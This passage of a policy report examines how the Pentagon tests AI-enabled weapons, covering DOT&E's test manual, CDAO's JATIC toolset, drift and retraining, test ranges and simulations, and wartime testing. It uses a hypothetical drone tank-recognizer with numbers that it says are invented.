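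The guidebook also goes beyond CDAO's frameworks, with chapters on methods and on work with contracting and requirements staff. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties. Such a proof might show that the drone's software always responds to the crew's off switch, but it could not show that the recognizer will identify every tank, because nobody can write an exact mathematical description of what a tank looks like.

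Detailed guidance on autonomous systems has come more slowly. DOT&E's manual covers these systems, but CDAO did not include its planned autonomy framework in the 2024 set. DTE&A has since been developing a separate guidebook on them.

A larger gap is generative AI, which the manual excludes along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. DOT&E planned to add both once test procedures matured. DTE&A likewise left the emerging problems of testing generative AI to later editions of its guidebook. If the recognizer's maker added a chatbot that described the video to the crew, the manual's AI rules would cover the recognizer but not the chatbot. The manual still requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", a problem best known from generative AI.

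The chatbot would still have to pass ordinary operational testing as part of the drone system. Testers might draw on the experience of CDAO, which reported in its 2024 slides that generative AI had made it even more important to evaluate people and AI as a unit.

### When a fielded model changes

Suppose the recognizer passes its operational test but begins to drift in its first winter in service. CDAO's model framework covers drift, and DTE&A's guidebook supports continued validation of fielded systems that learn. The manual requires monitoring. The program must have a plan for it, and test organizations must help detect drift in time and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the model.

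The contractor then retrains the recognizer on winter images. The new version may be better in snow but worse in the desert. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because training involves chance. Test plans must therefore state when and how often developers retrain a model, and what regression testing will follow. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

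The manual has the program manager set the criteria that trigger a new operational test, rather than requiring one after every retraining. One manager might order a test whenever the model changes, while another might wait until the drone gets a new camera. Both could comply with the manual, but the second would let a retrained recognizer reach crews without a new operational test.

DOT&E can object to a weak monitoring plan when it reviews the test strategy of a program under its oversight, because the plan is part of that strategy. It has less control over later updates if it has already accepted lenient criteria. It does not approve test strategies for programs outside its oversight.

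Repeated updates also make the golden test set less useful. If testers tell the contractor which hidden images the recognizer failed on, the contractor can fix those failures in the next version. After several rounds, the recognizer has been adjusted to suit those images, even if the contractor has never seen them. CDAO advises testers to save data for future use, and warns that they will almost certainly divide training and test data wrongly the first time. The manual requires a process for maintaining the independent set, but lists adding to it only among the things that testing "may include". A program could therefore keep using much the same images for years, and the recognizer's scores would gradually become a less reliable measure of how it performs in new conditions.

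## Who provides the software and test ranges for AI testing?

CDAO provides shared software for testing AI models through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), while TRMC plans and funds the ranges where testers test whole systems. JATIC's tools mostly test image recognition. DOT&E has sponsored its own software platform for research on AI testing, with no documented link to JATIC. Ranges have adapted more slowly than software, and in its fiscal 2025 report DOT&E was still asking for a credible simulated range for autonomous systems.

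### Why CDAO started JATIC

A military program can write its own software to test an AI model, but other programs may not be able to use it. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes AI testing in the Pentagon as fragmented, because programs build separate tools with few guarantees that they are mature or work with other software. Kitware is a software company with a JATIC contract, so it benefits from this argument. However, CDAO's 2024 slides cited similar evidence from the programs themselves, quoting a report on demand for AI testing which found that they were "investing locally" but still wanted support from the department. CDAO also saw too little expertise among testers and too few tools for realistic operating conditions.

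In August 2022, CDAO presented its vision for JATIC as a set of compatible programs that could test many kinds of AI model, on many computer systems and for a wide range of military tasks. At that stage JATIC was largely a new label for work begun at the JAIC. It included test harnesses, a test data capability and a "T&E Factory" of tools for testing algorithms. Less than a year earlier, Pinelis had listed all three as joint work with TRMC, but CDAO did not mention TRMC in the 2022 slides.

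The first call for prototypes was much narrower. On November 21, 2022, CDAO asked vendors for technology related to image classification, which labels a whole image, and object detection, which also marks where each object is, as Bennet (2022) reported. Bennet lists language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation and performance monitoring as "out-of-scope", apparently meaning the call did not cover them.

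CDAO later explained that JATIC tests only models because model-testing tools can serve many missions, while later stages of testing require more specialized knowledge. This was a practical way to start, but it left out the subjects closest to DOT&E's work, such as how a crew uses the system.

### The tools and how they fit together

CDAO built much of JATIC from existing research. Its 2024 list included these tools:

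| Tool | Use | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | Measure how well models withstand deliberate attacks | Two Six Technologies |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Supply attacks and defenses for such tests | IBM |
| Dataset analysis metrics library | Compare data sets and detect drift | ARiA |
| RealLabel | Find likely labeling errors | MORSE Corp |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Alter images as real cameras and conditions might | Kitware |
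| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | Show which parts of an image influenced a result | Kitware |

Armory and XAITK came out of programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Kitware based NRTK on its earlier research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

Tools collected in one place may still be incompatible. One tool may require a detector to give the corners of a box around each tank, while another requires the center and width. Engineers then have to write a converter. MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is a JATIC library that sets common standards to avoid this. Connecting five models to four test tools could take 20 converters, one for each pairing. With a common standard, nine are enough, one for each model and one for each tool.

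The standards also let testers combine tools. For example, NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes adapters for using NRTK's altered images in a MAITE evaluation. DataEval, which checks data sets, works with other JATIC tools when the data and models follow MAITE's standards. DataEval can also log drift after deployment, so JATIC now covers some of the performance monitoring that the 2022 call apparently left out.

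CDAO designed the libraries to plug into platforms that organizations already use to build and manage models. For organizations without one, it offered RAVEN, a package of open-source software that runs on anything from a single computer to a commercial cloud. In both cases, testers can automatically repeat a series of tests each time developers retrain a model.

Government staff and employees of certain government-sponsored research centers could join JATIC's software site with an official email address. Kitware also released XAITK and NRTK as open source, so contractors can run the same checks before they deliver a model.

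There is less evidence of who uses the tools. In 2022 CDAO reported that VORTEX, a platform from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had supported testing on several Pentagon programs that apply AI to video. But VORTEX predated the call for JATIC prototypes, and CDAO ended the same presentation by asking programs whether its tools were useful to them. In its 2024 slides, CDAO did not give a number of users or name a program that had accepted or rejected a model because of JATIC results.

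### Illustration: testing the drone recognizer with JATIC tools

The software company OpenTeams lists JATIC tools in an order that testers could follow: clean the data, compare it with operational data, alter the images, examine the model's results and store them for comparison. The numbers below are invented.

Testers have 1,000 images, each showing one tank, and the recognizer finds 920 of the tanks. DataEval then shows that 200 of the images are duplicates. The recognizer found the tank in every duplicate, which inflated its score. The testers remove the duplicates and score the recognizer again on the remaining 800 images. They then use NRTK to make a darker copy and a blurred copy of each image.

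| Images | Tanks found | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, with duplicates | 920 of 1,000 | 92% |
| Cleaned set | 720 of 800 | 90% |
| Cleaned set, darkened | 680 of 800 | 85% |
| Cleaned set, blurred | 560 of 800 | 70% |

The recognizer finds 40 fewer tanks when the images are darkened and 160 fewer when they are blurred. Blur is the more urgent problem, at least at the strengths the testers chose. XAITK might show that the recognizer depends heavily on the thin outline of the gun barrel, which blur erases. The contractor could then add blurred images to the training data or fit a steadier camera mount. Testers could also run a rival company's recognizer on the same images to see which one performs better.

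These scores do not show how often the camera's images will blur in flight, or whether real blur looks like NRTK's version. They also leave out false alarms, because every image contains a tank. Most importantly, no crew took part, so the scores do not show whether a crew is more likely to notice the blur and circle back or to trust an empty display and fly on. Only an operational test can show that, but DOT&E can use the scores to help design one, for instance by including flights in strong wind, when the camera shakes most.

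### JATIC's budget and status in 2026

JATIC's total cost is unclear. Kitware reported a one-year award of $2.2 million for the project's second phase, but that covers only one developer.

A broader budget line for CDAO's work on AI assurance gives a rough sense of scale. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, an entry in a commercial database of government spending, lists $12.4 million for fiscal 2023, $13.0 million for 2024 and $9.3 million for 2025. The line also paid for other work, such as CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, and HigherGov's description does not mention JATIC. The Pentagon requested nothing on this line for fiscal 2026, but it was consolidating its Responsible AI funding and moving it elsewhere, so the work did not necessarily end.

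Staffing may be a bigger problem than the missing budget line. Oliverio reported that most posts were vacant in the Responsible AI Division, which HigherGov describes as responsible for developing, buying, testing and integrating AI assurance tools.

In July 2026, CDAO's resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, still listed JATIC and also linked to DOT&E's website. Stanley promised that existing programs would continue after the autumn renaming. These presumably include JATIC, although Vincent does not mention it. Some of the developers are moving beyond images. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes MAGNET, a toolkit, still in development, for evaluating generative AI.

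### DOT&E's harness and a newer government request

In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E described a "T&E harness", a shared software platform for AI testing. Researchers used it to take example systems through the test process, and DOT&E wanted to turn their work into practical tools for training testers. The JAIC had bought its earlier harness mainly to score vendors' models.

DOT&E's harness probably came from the university team, led by Virginia Tech, that also reviewed DOT&E's test policies. Freeman and Kerr report that this DOT&E-sponsored team worked with industry and other government organizations to develop an "AI/ML Test Hub" for fast and consistent assessments. Freeman had already written about harnesses for learning systems in a 2022 conference paper, which *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning* (2024) cites.

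DOT&E did not mention JATIC or CDAO when it described the harness. Freeman and Kerr's list of abbreviations includes TRMC but not CDAO or JATIC. CDAO could have been one of the unnamed government partners, but nothing in either account connects the harness to JATIC.

The projects overlapped. DOT&E's researchers studied how to test whether an optical sensor copes with real-world conditions, which is close to NRTK's purpose. They also built CODEX, a tool that helps testers choose test data covering a given range of conditions. For the recognizer, such a tool could show that a test set has many snow scenes and many tanks but no tanks in snow. In the same year DOT&E set up a repository where testers could find and compare software testing tools, although under line 2.1.3 of the Pathway, CDAO was to lead on a repository of AI test tools. Separate projects can produce better ideas, and DOT&E needs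 some independence from the offices whose systems it judges. But testers may have to search two collections and convert data between them, which is the problem JATIC was supposed to solve.

DOT&E may find it hard to continue such research. The Defense Department comptroller lists a request of $112.4 million for DOT&E's account in fiscal 2027, about two-thirds less than the $336.1 million it had in fiscal 2026. The account pays for far more than AI, and the total does not show what would happen to the harness.

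Another harness may come from outside these offices. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requested proposals for one, due by March 24. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, the program, MYSTIC DEPOT, was meant to assess "any AI system" against government criteria, including on classified networks and on computers cut off from outside networks.

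MYSTIC DEPOT was far more ambitious than JATIC's first call. The government wanted automated attacks on models, simulated network failures, and comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such comparisons could help show whether a drone crew does better with the recognizer than without it, but only in a controlled environment. DefenseScoop does not mention a role for DOT&E, CDAO or TRMC, and the offices would need to agree on standards before testers could use the new harness alongside JATIC.

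### Ranges and simulations

Participants in the August 2023 workshop found that test ranges lacked what was needed for realistic tests of AI and autonomous systems. One proposal was for portable test kits, which could let testers bring specialized equipment to a range instead of waiting for every range to buy its own. CDAO also had a study of gaps in what it called a National AI T&E Infrastructure Capability. CDAO's 2024 slides quote a report on demand and gaps that may have come from this study, but the quoted passages do not identify which ranges or instruments were missing.

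The Air Force also lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI as rigorously as its other weapons, according to a National Academies study reported by Federal News Network. Much of its test infrastructure was designed for physical weapons. A range built for missiles may have radar to track them but no way to record what an AI model detected or why its operator overruled it. The difficulty of testing AI is common across federal agencies, according to the study.

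In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E asked the ranges to work with the services and TRMC on safe areas where several unmanned systems can operate together. These areas would need radio frequencies set aside for the tests, up-to-date stand-ins for other systems, and instruments that record effects on the mission. Testing one drone on an empty range would not show whether its radio link still works when 20 others are in the air.

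DOT&E wanted a credible synthetic (simulated) range for autonomous systems. It would support software-in-the-loop testing, which runs a drone's actual software in a simulated world. It would also support hardware-in-the-loop testing, which adds real equipment, such as the drone's onboard computer, that might overheat or respond too slowly. Testers could run thousands of simulated flights overnight, including ones too dangerous to fly. DOT&E warned that testers must rigorously check simulations before relying on them.

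In a simulator, the AI from DARPA's autonomous dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation made test pilots shut the system down. A better flight simulation alone would not have revealed how the pilots would react. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that the pilots' reactions led Wallin to urge programs to involve operators well before operational testing.

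TRMC's recent work for AI is harder to trace. DOT&E wrote that it was working with TRMC to adapt the center's reference architecture, a common plan for organizing data and systems, for operational and live fire testing. The aim was to connect engineering and test data throughout a system's life. For the recognizer, this could let operational testers look up which earlier version failed on blurred images and whether the contractor had fixed it. DOT&E also wrote that TRMC and the services were building "digital ecosystems" so that testers could share some digital tools. Both projects could help AI testers, but neither is specifically for AI, and DOT&E did not mention any AI range or portable kit that TRMC had completed.

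The chapter refers to TRMC repeatedly but never mentions CDAO, partly because it is mostly about ranges, which are TRMC's field. DOT&E also mentioned working with R&E, which now includes CDAO. Still, the chapter covers shared digital tools and the skills needed to test AI-enabled systems, so DOT&E had an obvious place to mention JATIC if it relied on it.

### Testing AI during a war

Better ranges may not be enough if AI changes faster than testers can schedule time on them. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said in March 2025 that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI. He praised the services' long experience with testing but said it suited software upgraded every couple of years. In a war, AI might need updates within hours or days, as conditions change and the enemy learns to deceive it.

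Shanahan suggested that military units could do some of this testing themselves, perhaps with specially qualified members, instead of always sending updates to a central facility. Portable kits would suit this approach. A drone unit could run a retrained recognizer on stored images, fly briefly over known targets, and go back to the old version if the new one did worse. But the unit would be testing its own equipment while under pressure to use it, so its results would be less independent than a DOT&E assessment.

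Shanahan was speaking at the launch of a CNAS report on testing AI and autonomous systems. In it, CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to such systems, since losing an uncrewed aircraft does not endanger a pilot. More flexible rules could speed up tests and let testers try riskier situations. Shanahan also warned that competition with China could tempt the Pentagon to field AI before testing it properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine included no official response to his criticism.
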